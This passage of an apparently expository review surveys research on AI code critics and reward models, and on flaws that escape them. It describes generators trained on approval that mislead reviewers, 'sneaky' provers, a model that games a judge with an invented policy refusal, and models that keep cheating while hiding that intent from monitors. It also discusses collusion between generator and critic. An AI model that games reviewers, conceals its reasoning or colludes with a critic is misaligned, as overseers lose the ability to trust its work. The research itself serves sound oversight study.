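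McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The first raters had clearly missed a good deal, but the 24 per cent seems to count only answers that the critic had already flagged. If so, the comparison exaggerates how much the critiques helped reviewers find problems.

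Without the search procedure, CriticGPT also learned from training on planted bugs to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. On natural errors, this version could be less thorough than ChatGPT, although McAleese and colleagues thought this was partly due to its smaller training budget.

An early critic failed to help people with hard competition problems. Contractors saw two programs, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running either. Giving them critiques of both programs made no significant difference. ChatGPT had produced correct solutions only after many samples, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in the incorrect ones. Hidden flaws should also survive training longest on problems this hard. However, the critic wrote only one critique per program, and a stronger critic or a longer search might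 have done better.

### Reviewers who look where the critic points

Professional developers may also stop looking for defects on their own once they have a critic's comments. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and recruited 29 developers to review the code. Some reviews started from scratch, some started from a review by ChatGPT, and others started from a review that the researchers presented as automatically generated and that named every planted issue.

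ChatGPT's reviews named 42 per cent of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50 per cent, the same as developers working alone. If they had searched independently of ChatGPT and as well as those working alone, they would have found about half of the remaining 58 per cent, for a total of roughly 71 per cent. Instead they added very little. They kept most of ChatGPT's findings and largely stayed on the lines it had commented on. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's reviews.

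The developers who received the complete review usually reported every planted issue. A better critic therefore helps, but the flaws that the reviewer and critic miss together become much the same as those the critic misses. Flaws that evade the critic are then more dangerous than they would be if reviewers kept searching independently. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments. Each condition had only 24 reviews, and most of the planted issues concerned maintainability rather than wrong behaviour, so the size of the effect may differ for serious bugs.

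### Training a model to write convincing errors

McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to plant bugs, since these might resemble a model's own mistakes more closely than bugs inserted by contractors. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) did part of this by fine-tuning a model on pairs of correct and faulty programs and using it to produce 12,629 buggy programs. However, the model learned to imitate typical human mistakes rather than to hide bugs from reviewers.

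Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to get errors past a checker, using grade-school maths problems with known answers. The model, called the prover, writes a solution, and a much smaller verifier scores how convincing it is. The prover receives a role with each problem. In the "helpful" role it is rewarded for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that are wrong and convincing.

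Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last line penalises every solution that is no more convincing than average, whether or not it fits the role. A version of the reward that always put the role first worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find errors.

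In each round of training, a fresh verifier first learned to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds. A fresh prover then trained against it. The sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as correct ones, but this took longer in later rounds. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. Separate attacks, each limited to 8,000 training steps, all failed after the first round against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pre-training compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to some attacks until round four.

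The errors also became subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might be sound except for one equation that mistranslated the problem's wording. When GPT-4 scored small portions of each solution, the average score rose over the rounds, but the worst portion still scored very low, so a stronger model could locate the flaw. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging the sneaky ones. Kirchner and colleagues admit that the design of this pilot study was flawed, so the result is only tentative evidence that errors shaped to fool a small model also fool hurried people.

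This is a special case because the sneaky role rewards the prover for being wrong. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version without roles, where the only reward was the verifier's score, which is much closer to ordinary training on approval. They continued each round until fewer than a fifth of the prover's solutions were correct or training reached its limit. Provers generally took longer to fool verifiers that had learned from earlier failures. In another flawed pilot study, people's accuracy in judging these solutions did not change significantly from round to round. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training on a judge's approval can produce wrong answers, but not that those answers become harder for people to judge.

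Contractors found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check as the rounds went on. A prover trained only for correct answers became more accurate than the helpful prover, but people struggled to follow its solutions. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost in exchange for easier checking a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to be easy to check.

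This depends on having ground truth for the training problems, because the verifier improves by learning which convincing solutions were wrong. Developers who train on reviewers' approval often lack that information.

### Newer critics and larger codebases

Critics have improved a great deal since the 2022 and 2024 results. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on Python programs. The best model scored 0.98 out of 1 at telling correct programs from flawed ones, about the same as human experts. The paper also tested whether models could identify what was wrong with an argument about a program's correctness. The best model did so 77 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a human expert.

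The best model and the expert both did worse when the argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The model identified the problem in 40 per cent of these cases and the expert in 26 per cent. In code review, a critic may likewise reject a bad program but blame the wrong line, and the generator can then change that line and leave the real flaw in place. But experts often disagreed about the errors in these arguments, so some apparent failures may reflect ambiguous cases.

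Critics miss some planted bugs because the code alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested functions that each broke a convention in some field, such as insurance or aviation maintenance. Detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the function and the model. One function interpolated interest rates linearly when it should have used a log-linear method. In all five runs of one experiment, the reviewing model flagged a sorting assumption instead and marked the function correct. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages mean little, but the example shows how a critic can comment on code in detail and still approve its main error.

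Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, studied natural errors by collecting Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. An AI auditor from another company caught 10.7 per cent of these in a single reading. In eight readings it caught 30 per cent at least once, but it also flagged 16 per cent of the correct functions. The same auditor did far better on planted errors in scientific reports, flagging 23 of 25 cases in which the report, the results file and the run log all gave the same wrong result.

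The two tasks are too different for the gap to measure the effect of planting. Some planted faults were also hard to catch. The auditor flagged only 65 of 140 items with faults injected into data, while a checking program based on the data's documentation flagged 92. Each caught faults the other missed, and together they flagged 112. The low rate on the Python functions is still a useful warning, because the visible tests had removed the easier errors before the auditor saw the code, and training on approval can remove easy errors in a similar way.

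Auditors may have missed some errors because the specifications were unclear. Three families of auditor all missed the same 57 of the 110 defective functions. Two AI raters judged that the written specifications for 44 of these did not settle what each function should do. Dong did this analysis after seeing the results. It suggests that clearer specifications might expose flaws that a stronger critic would still miss.

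Many planted-bug benchmarks still use short programs or single files. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), for example, puts up to nine vulnerabilities in one file. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers changes to whole repositories, but uses natural bugs rather than planted ones. The team traced 1,000 bugs in open-source projects back to the pull requests containing them and gave AI reviewers access to the full repository. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named 71.9 per cent of the bugs in its top five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, named 47.7 per cent.

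The success rate was lower for bugs that human reviewers had missed. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2 per cent of those discovered only later. AI reviewers also did much worse on a company's private code, with drops of up to 25.5 points. Bugs there were less often visible in the changed lines, and finding them more often required knowledge of the wider project. AI reviewers sometimes trusted a misleading code comment or description of the change, and a code-writing AI could learn to exploit that trust.

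Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1 per cent of the bugs, because people had caught half of them and the AI caught 64.2 per cent of the other half. This assumes that people would still find the same bugs when shown the AI's comments, which the experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives good reason to doubt. Benchmarks of this kind also cannot include bugs that nobody has found.

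### Why trained flaws may differ from planted ones

A catch rate depends on which flaws are in the test. Training can shift the generator's errors towards kinds that reviewers tend to miss, as in the worked example of training on approval. The catch rate for planted flaws may therefore be far higher than the rate for flaws in the code that reviewers later see.

Reporting a separate catch rate for each kind of flaw would solve part of this problem, because developers could then recalculate the overall rate as the generator's errors change. They would still have no rate for kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant. The individual rates may also fall during training if the generator learns to surround a flaw with reassuring comments or unusually tidy code.

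Planting flaws that a critic misses makes the test more like training, but contractors can try only a few variations. Under the rule for CriticGPT, a bug qualified even if the critic caught it in two out of three attempts. A generator in training can produce thousands of variations, and training rewards those that get past review most reliably. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their flaws, too, may differ from those of deceptive models or models trained against an opponent.

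Planted flaws also differ in being deliberate, which can make them a poor test for tools that look inside a model for signs of deception. Wen and colleagues found that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, detected deception that researchers had deliberately trained into a model but not the misleading behaviour that arose from training on approval.

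## Training experiments: what models learn when approval is the reward

To find out which errors training itself causes, researchers have to train a generator on approval, or a proxy for it, and check its output against ground truth before and after training. Wen and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind on code in 2024.

### Two easy tests and ten student reviewers

The generator was Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small open model. Wen and colleagues first trained it to imitate correct solutions from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming problems, and then ran reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems. APPS problems have 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

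The team had too few human verdicts on code to train a reward model, so it needed a simple substitute for a reviewer. In a pilot study, reviewers mostly judged a program by running simple tests on it, 2.4 on average. The team therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were the ones that the most programs from the starting model passed. This reward correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between reviewers (0.63). Ground-truth correctness correlated less closely with the verdicts, at 0.49.

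Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes per program, did not know which version of the model had written it, and earned the most for verdicts that were both confident and correct. They could write test cases and run the code. The interface disabled copying to stop them from pasting programs into ChatGPT, so they did not have the kind of help an AI critic gives.

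After training, approval was 14.3 points higher, but correctness had hardly changed. The reviewers' verdicts were wrong 45.7 per cent of the time, up from 31.3, and their false approval rate rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on problems that both versions of the generator got wrong, about 100 of the 250, so the rise can't come from the trained generator failing on different problems. Nor did the student reviewers put in less effort, as they spent slightly longer on the trained generator's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten made more errors than before, though with so few reviewers the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

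The trained generator's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. In one example, the starting model put its logic in a short function called `check`, where reviewers easily found the mistake. The trained model solved the same problem with many nested loops and conditions. Its program passed only 26.8 per cent of the APPS tests, against 58.3 per cent for the starting model's, but it passed every test that the reviewer wrote. Reviewers also tended to look first for expressions such as `b[i-2]`, which can reach past the end of a list, and the trained model wrote fewer of them.

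The reward did not favour unreadable code, because a test gives the same result however the code looks. The tangled style was more likely a by-product, perhaps of handling special cases one at a time until the easy tests passed. It would then be a result of selection rather than concealment, although the effect on reviewers was the same. They could no longer follow the logic, so they ran simple tests instead, which was the kind of check the generator had learned to pass.

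As a control, Wen and colleagues trained another copy of the generator, rewarding it only for programs that passed all the tests. Correctness improved, the false approval rate rose far less than in the main experiment, and reviewers became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that the damage came from the gap between the reward and actual correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

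The probe that missed this generator's bad programs was built to catch a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it sees a trigger. The method compares the model's internal activity when it answers "yes" and "no" to whether it is a helpful AI, and uses the difference as a detector. Wen and colleagues replaced this simple detector with a small neural network and tuned it, but the network still did little better than guessing. A probe of this kind can only find what the model represents internally, so it would fail if the generator had no internal sign that its programs were wrong. The failure is therefore at least consistent with plain selection.

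The generator learned through reinforcement learning to pass two easy tests. Reviewers' verdicts played no part in this training, but the reviewers relied on much the same evidence as the tests. The experiment therefore shows how training a model on a weak proxy can also mislead people whose checks have the same weakness. A critic that proposed harder test inputs might have closed much of the gap between the code reviewers approved and the code that was correct.

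### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but came to doubt it, and they explain why in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute Wen and colleagues' claim that the experiment shows this happening under ordinary training conditions.

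They mainly criticise a second task from the same study, in which a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. On this task too, false approvals had risen by more than 20 points. But the training code cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86 to 89 per cent of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could respond only to how convincing an argument sounded.

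Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, which meant switching to a newer generator, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50. When they shortened the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original pattern depended on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text. They tested only one of the study's two reward models for this task and did not repeat the human evaluation.

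The criticism of the code task is milder. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the limit of 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the generator saw only part of those problems. Its programs also had to fit within 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training, but say they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

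The control experiment gives some reason to agree with them. The generator trained on ground truth probably worked under the same limits, and if so, the limits alone do not cause a large rise in false approvals. They could still have made the rise larger, because a generator that is given half a problem will rarely solve it, and hidden flaws last longest where correct code is rare.

In a reply published with Chandna and colleagues' critique, Wen and colleagues say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate reviewers who don't have time to read it. That is a reasonable scenario to study, but the original paper did not mention either choice, and both make the story task a poor guide to what happens when the reward model can see what it is judging. The code result holds up better, though nobody seems to have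 repeated it with human reviewers.

Other experiments have found that rewards based on tests can teach cheating that carries over to new tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured what share of the programs that passed the visible tests had done so by cheating. After reinforcement learning, the share on LeetCode programming exercises was 14 per cent for one model and 10 per cent for two others. The rates were higher on HumanEval, whose problems are easier, perhaps because successful cheating also takes some skill.

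### Training against a critic

Among these experiments, *RLAC* comes closest to code review with an AI critic, although no person takes part. Let $c$ stand for one thing that a correct answer must get right, such as the output for a particular input, and let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if answer $a$ to request $s$ passes that check and 0 if it fails. An answer is correct only if it passes every check, so its correctness equals its worst result, $\min_c R(s,a,c)$. Nobody can try every possible input to a program, so a critic $\pi^c$ proposes the check. The training objective for the generator $\pi^g$ becomes

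$$\max_{\pi^g}\ \min_{\pi^c}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^g,\ c \sim \pi^c}\left[R(s,a,c)\right]$$

If the critic always found the check on which the answer did worst, only correct programs would earn the full reward. But if the critic never proposes an input that triggers a certain bug, programs with that bug earn the full reward too. For the file function, a critic that tried "/etc/passwd" and "/safedir/../etc/passwd" but never "/safedir-old/keys.txt" would not penalize the prefix check.

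In each round, the generator writes eight programs per problem and the critic proposes two test inputs for each program. A validator, rather than the critic, determines whether a program passes by running each input through it and a reference program and comparing the outputs. If the program fails the test, the critic scores 1 and the generator 0. If it passes, the scores are reversed. Both models then learn from pairs of their own better and worse attempts.

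This validator is outside the game but not fully independent. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote the reference programs, and the generator in the main comparison started from the same model. The researchers kept only references that scored very well on the dataset's own tests, reaching 99.7 per cent accuracy, but GPT-4o had written those tests and some were faulty. The validator would miss any error shared by the generator and the reference program. The final evaluation avoids this problem because it uses tests from public benchmarks.

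On those benchmarks the average score rose from 55.1 to 56.6 per cent. Training on the dataset's full test suites gave an average of 55.9 per cent and needed about 40 times as many test runs. Training with a fixed reward model lowered the HumanEval score from 91.5 to 89.0 per cent.

#### Fewer errors or better-hidden ones

*RLAC* attributes the frozen critic's falling detection rate, from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent of its tests, to the generator learning to exploit that critic's habits. The critic's tests became small variations on earlier ones, and the generator got past them by simplifying or shortening its programs instead of fixing the bugs. However, the detection rate is a product of two factors, and better code lowers the first:

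$$\text{detection rate} = P(\text{program is wrong}) \times P(\text{test exposes the error} \mid \text{program is wrong})$$

The HumanEval results give a rough estimate of how much each factor contributed. With the frozen critic, the share of problems that the generator failed fell from 8.5 to 7.9 per cent, a relative drop of 7 per cent. That alone would have lowered the detection rate to about 39 per cent. The rate fell to 33.9 per cent, so the chance of exposing an error in a wrong program must also have fallen, by about 14 per cent. With the co-trained critic, failures fell by 21 per cent in relative terms, but the detection rate stayed above 39 per cent, so that critic must have become better at exposing the remaining errors.

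The estimate is fragile because the improvement with the frozen critic is a single HumanEval problem, and the critic was reviewing programs for different, harder problems, where errors may have declined faster. A direct answer would require the critic's detection rate on programs that fail a hidden test suite, which is one minus its false approval rate.

The biography experiment in *RLAC* provides better evidence. The critic challenges a claim, and the validator checks it against Wikipedia. The generators trained against the frozen and co-trained critics ended up almost equally accurate, with 82.5 and 81.7 per cent of their claims correct. Late in training, however, about 81 per cent of the frozen critic's challenges were to correct claims, compared with about 60 per cent of the co-trained critic's. Random challenges would have hit correct claims about 82 per cent of the time, so the frozen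 critic was by then barely better than chance. It may have been weak from the start, because only the co-trained critic learned from the validator. The generator trained against the frozen critic also learned to say less. The number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8, while the other generator's rose to 21.6.

A frozen critic has the same blind spots on every task, which makes them easier for a model to learn. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) isolates this effect with 64 prompts and a checker that accepts one wrong answer for each. It varies how many prompts share the same wrong answer while keeping the overall false approval rate constant. The model exploited the checker more when more prompts shared the answer. This effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so it depended on the model applying what it learned on one prompt to others. A race condition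 that a critic always misses could earn approval in every file-handling task, while a wrong answer accepted on only one prompt loses reward on the other 63.

### Overseers with chosen defects

Human reviewers fail for many reasons, which makes it hard to tell which of their failures a critic can correct. Experiments in 2025 avoided this problem by simulating the reviewer in a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The generator, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, saw six good words and four bad ones and gave a one-word clue. A fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad one. The true score was the number of good words guessed, so it was exact and easy to compute.

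The reward was a simulated overseer's estimate of each clue's score. One overseer was *negligent* and ignored two of the four bad words. Another was *biased* and considered every word, but counted only half the similarity between the clue and two of the bad ones. The generator trained with a flawless overseer had a true score of 3.29. The one trained with the negligent overseer had a true score of 2.78, but the overseer estimated it at 4.22.

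The researchers then made the generator adversarial by adding a bonus that grew with the gap between the flawed overseer's score and the score from one without the flaw. Clues that were worse than they looked therefore earned extra reward. This is a useful stress test because ordinary training might miss a weakness that the bonus rewards the generator for exploiting.

They also tried two forms of help. In one, the generator named the words it was aiming at, and the overseer only had to decide whether the guesser would pick all of them. The other added a critic, trained alongside the generator, that made at most three claims that some bad word would come before one of the targets. The overseer then only had to check those claims. Each table cell shows the result without the bonus, then with it. "Verdicts right" is stricter in the first row, where the overseer had to give the exact score rather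 than accept or reject.

| Set-up | Negligent overseer: true score | Verdicts right | Biased overseer: true score | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 2.78 → 1.73 | 43% → 25% | 2.69 → 1.46 | 41% → 22% |
| Generator names its targets | 2.70 → 2.35 | 71% → 67% | 2.76 → 2.38 | 71% → 65% |
| Named targets and a critic | 2.95 → 2.87 | 91% → 91% | 2.60 → 2.40 | 72% → 65% |

The critic protected the negligent overseer almost completely, even from a hostile generator. This follows largely from the design, because an overseer that only checks claims never needs to look for bad words itself. The critic did not help the biased overseer any more than naming the targets already had. It could point at the right bad word, but the overseer would underrate the danger and dismiss the warning.

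The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study resemble the negligent overseer, since they usually reported every planted issue when the review they were given was complete. A developer who thinks nobody will swap a file between the time a program checks it and the time it opens it is more like the biased overseer, and will approve code with a race condition even though the critic has correctly described it.

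The trained generator was also a weak attacker. When the researchers replaced it with a best-of-$n$ search over clues, the true score with a critic, a biased overseer and the hostile bonus was 1.16, while the overseer's estimate was 3.86. The critic still fully protected the negligent overseer. So the modest losses in the table's last pair of columns probably reflect the small model's limits more than the method's strength.

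### Judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge model that reasons at length before giving its verdict is harder to fool than one that only outputs a score. They used general requests, such as essays, rather than code. Following the design of Gao and colleagues, they treated the scores of one strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. They then trained generators on the smaller judges' scores and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

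Training with judges that didn't reason led to the usual overoptimisation. Most generators reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but the scores they received from the strong judge eventually fell. Using larger judges for training delayed the fall and raised the peak, but neither larger judges nor a drift penalty prevented it.

With judges that reasoned, both scores rose. The strong judge's score climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps, then rose sharply. This would usually count as a success, but Liu and colleagues concluded otherwise after reading what the generator wrote.

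One request was for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed. The generator, based on Llama-3.1-8B, refused on the grounds that platform policy prohibited writing essays. It then added a marker suggesting the response was over, a note praising the response for correctly refusing, and a quote from an invented policy that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the instructions for the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, to target this strategy, but the trick still worked.

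The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from another company. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared answers with those of a baseline model, the generator scored 89.6 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. Generators built on two other models scored lower. A further version, trained by a judge that compared pairs of answers, learned to add requirements that its own answer met to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as genuine and marked the competing answer down for ignoring them.

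A judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not predict how training on it would turn out. The 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet training on the larger judge led to a collapse that gpt-oss-120b detected, while training on the smaller one led to a failure that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. The difference seems to arise because the reasoning judges had been trained to copy gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that step, gpt-oss-120b again detected the generator's tricks. A judge that copies another's reasoning may well miss the same flaws, so a generator that learns to fool the first judge also fools the second.

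Any person would immediately reject an invented refusal, so in Wen and colleagues' terms the generator had exploited $R^{\text{train}}$ but not $R^{\text{human}}$. The result is still a warning to developers who use a stronger model in place of ground truth, because the stronger model gave its highest scores to worthless answers.

When a generator writes out its reasoning before answering, a judge can inspect the reasoning as well as the answer, but penalising what the judge finds there can backfire. In 2025 a team at OpenAI led by Bowen Baker penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks, and found that the model could keep cheating but stop writing about it. Such training can destroy one of the few kinds of evidence that can distinguish concealment from an honest mistake.

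### The designs side by side

These experiments differ so much in who approved the output, and in what counted as the truth, that their percentages cannot be compared directly.

| Experiment | What approved the output | Critic | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, code | Two easy tests in training, ten students afterwards | None | Every APPS test for the problem |
| Chandna and colleagues, story questions | A reward model | None | An answer key |
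| *RLAC*, code | A validator with a model-written reference program | Frozen or co-trained | Public benchmark tests |
| Codenames | Simulated overseers with chosen defects | None or co-trained | The exact game score |
| Liu and colleagues, general requests | A small model judge | None | None, only a larger judge and the researchers' own reading |

None of the experiments in the table trained a generator on approval from people who reviewed code with a critic's help. Wen and colleagues used human reviewers without AI help, while *RLAC* and the Codenames experiments used critics but no people. The missing experiment is close to one that McAleese and colleagues described but could not afford, which would train one generator on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ones. To measure flaws that evade the critic, it would also need assisted reviewers to judge both generators' code, and hidden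 tests to show how many of their approvals were false.

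## When the generator and the critic share training

A generator and its critic are often built from the same model. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a partly trained model, and the two models in *RLAC* share a base. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) freezes one model and trains two small add-ons, called adapters, one for writing code and the other for criticising it. Some self-training methods go further and use a single model to produce answers and judge them.

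Sharing training between the generator and the critic costs less than training them separately, and the critic needs roughly the generator's ability to follow its code. But related models may let each other's flaws through. People often call this collusion, a word that covers four different situations. The table describes each one for a generator that has left a race condition in its file function.

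| Situation | Why the critic reports nothing | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | Neither model recognises the race condition as a flaw | The critic misses this generator's flaws more often than equally hard flaws from elsewhere, however the code is styled |
| Self-preference | The critic is lenient towards code that resembles its own | Restyling the same program changes the verdict |
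| Shared reward | Training paid the critic when the reviewer approved | Reports of known flaws become rarer during training, and recover under a different reward |
| Deliberate cooperation | The critic knows the flaw and its author, and keeps quiet to help | The critic can name the flaw and identify the author, and keeps quiet only for its partner |

The approval record looks the same in all four cases, showing flawed code and no comment. Strictly speaking, collusion means that both models act so that a flaw goes unreported, which includes only shared rewards and deliberate cooperation. Only deliberate cooperation requires intent.

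### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose a generator misses 20 per cent of the flaws that arise while it writes and repairs the rest, and a critic also misses 20 per cent of flaws. If their misses are independent, $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4$ per cent of flaws escape both. If the critic instead misses 70 per cent of the flaws the generator missed, 14 per cent escape both.

The critic can have the same overall miss rate in both cases. If it misses only 7.5 per cent of the flaws the generator would have noticed, its overall miss rate is still $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.075 = 20$ per cent, so it would catch four in five in a test with flaws from every source. But the generator has already repaired the flaws it noticed, and the critic catches only three in ten of those that remain. A catch rate measured on flaws planted by contractors may be closer to four in five, because those flaws did not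 come from the generator.

The correlation between the two models' misses in this example is 0.625, which is high. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. At a correlation of 0.21, both models would miss 7.4 per cent of flaws, and the critic would miss 37 per cent of the flaws the generator missed. The correlation may well be higher for two models with a common base than the average over ten judges.

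Measuring such overlap takes some care, because accurate models agree most of the time anyway. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. The usual correction, called error consistency, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

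If the two models agreed on 91 per cent of questions, $k$ would be $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for how confident each model was.

Nine judge models then marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since better models both earn higher marks and resemble the judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored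 41 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the likely mechanism. A judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. Judges in the study overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family, and underrated stronger ones.

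Using a critic from a different provider than the generator may help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even across developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests rather than code. It is also correlational, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing how capable it is.

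Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the practical cost across 37 models and nine benchmarks, none of which involved writing code. They asked how much a solver's accuracy would rise if it kept drawing answers until a verifier accepted one. In the limit this gain is

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{correct})$$

The gain was largest when solver and verifier came from different families, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Training models to reason made them better at checking other families' answers but worse at checking their own. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already do most of the checking while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of the Qwen3 models' answers, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of answers from two older families. This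 fits the arithmetic above, because a model that fixes every flaw it can detect leaves only flaws that it would also miss as a verifier.

### Leniency towards familiar code

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of humans or other models, and self-recognition as its ability to distinguish its own outputs from theirs. A model can prefer its own text without recognising it, perhaps because it favours the style it also writes in.

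Self-preference is often justified, since a strong model's own answer may be the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers, including short Python programs, to separate justified self-preference from harmful self-preference. Strong judges favoured their own answers mostly when those answers were right. But when a large judge's own program was wrong and its rival's was right, the judge chose its own in roughly 50 to 75 per cent of cases. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

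That result does not establish leniency, because a judge that repeated the mistake it made when writing the program would produce the same figures. To distinguish the two explanations, we need to know how unrelated judges rate the same code and whether the preference persists when the style changes.

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, chose its own programs over DeepSeek-V3's 75 per cent of the time. In the same comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 chose Haiku's programs 63 and 64 per cent of the time. This gap of about 11 points remained when both programs passed their tests or both failed, so better judgement of correctness did not explain it. Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and type annotations and gave local variables neutral names, without changing how the programs worked. After these changes,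 Haiku's preference for its own programs was no longer statistically significant.

Haiku seems to favour documented code, whoever writes it. When it compared programs by Gemini and DeepSeek and only one was documented, it chose that one 76 per cent of the time. The other three pairs of models showed no clear self-preference. A generator trained on such a critic's approval would probably learn to write more documentation, whether or not the two share a base model. Developers can easily remove this bias by showing the critic a copy of the code without comments or other documentation, although comments sometimes contain information that a critic needs.

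Barkhordar and Thapa also tested whether models can recognise their own code, which deliberate cooperation would normally require. They showed five models single programs and asked each model whether it had written them. Accuracy was between 49 and 58 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. GPT-5 never identified a program as its own. When models had to pick their own program from a pair, most tended to pick the longer one.

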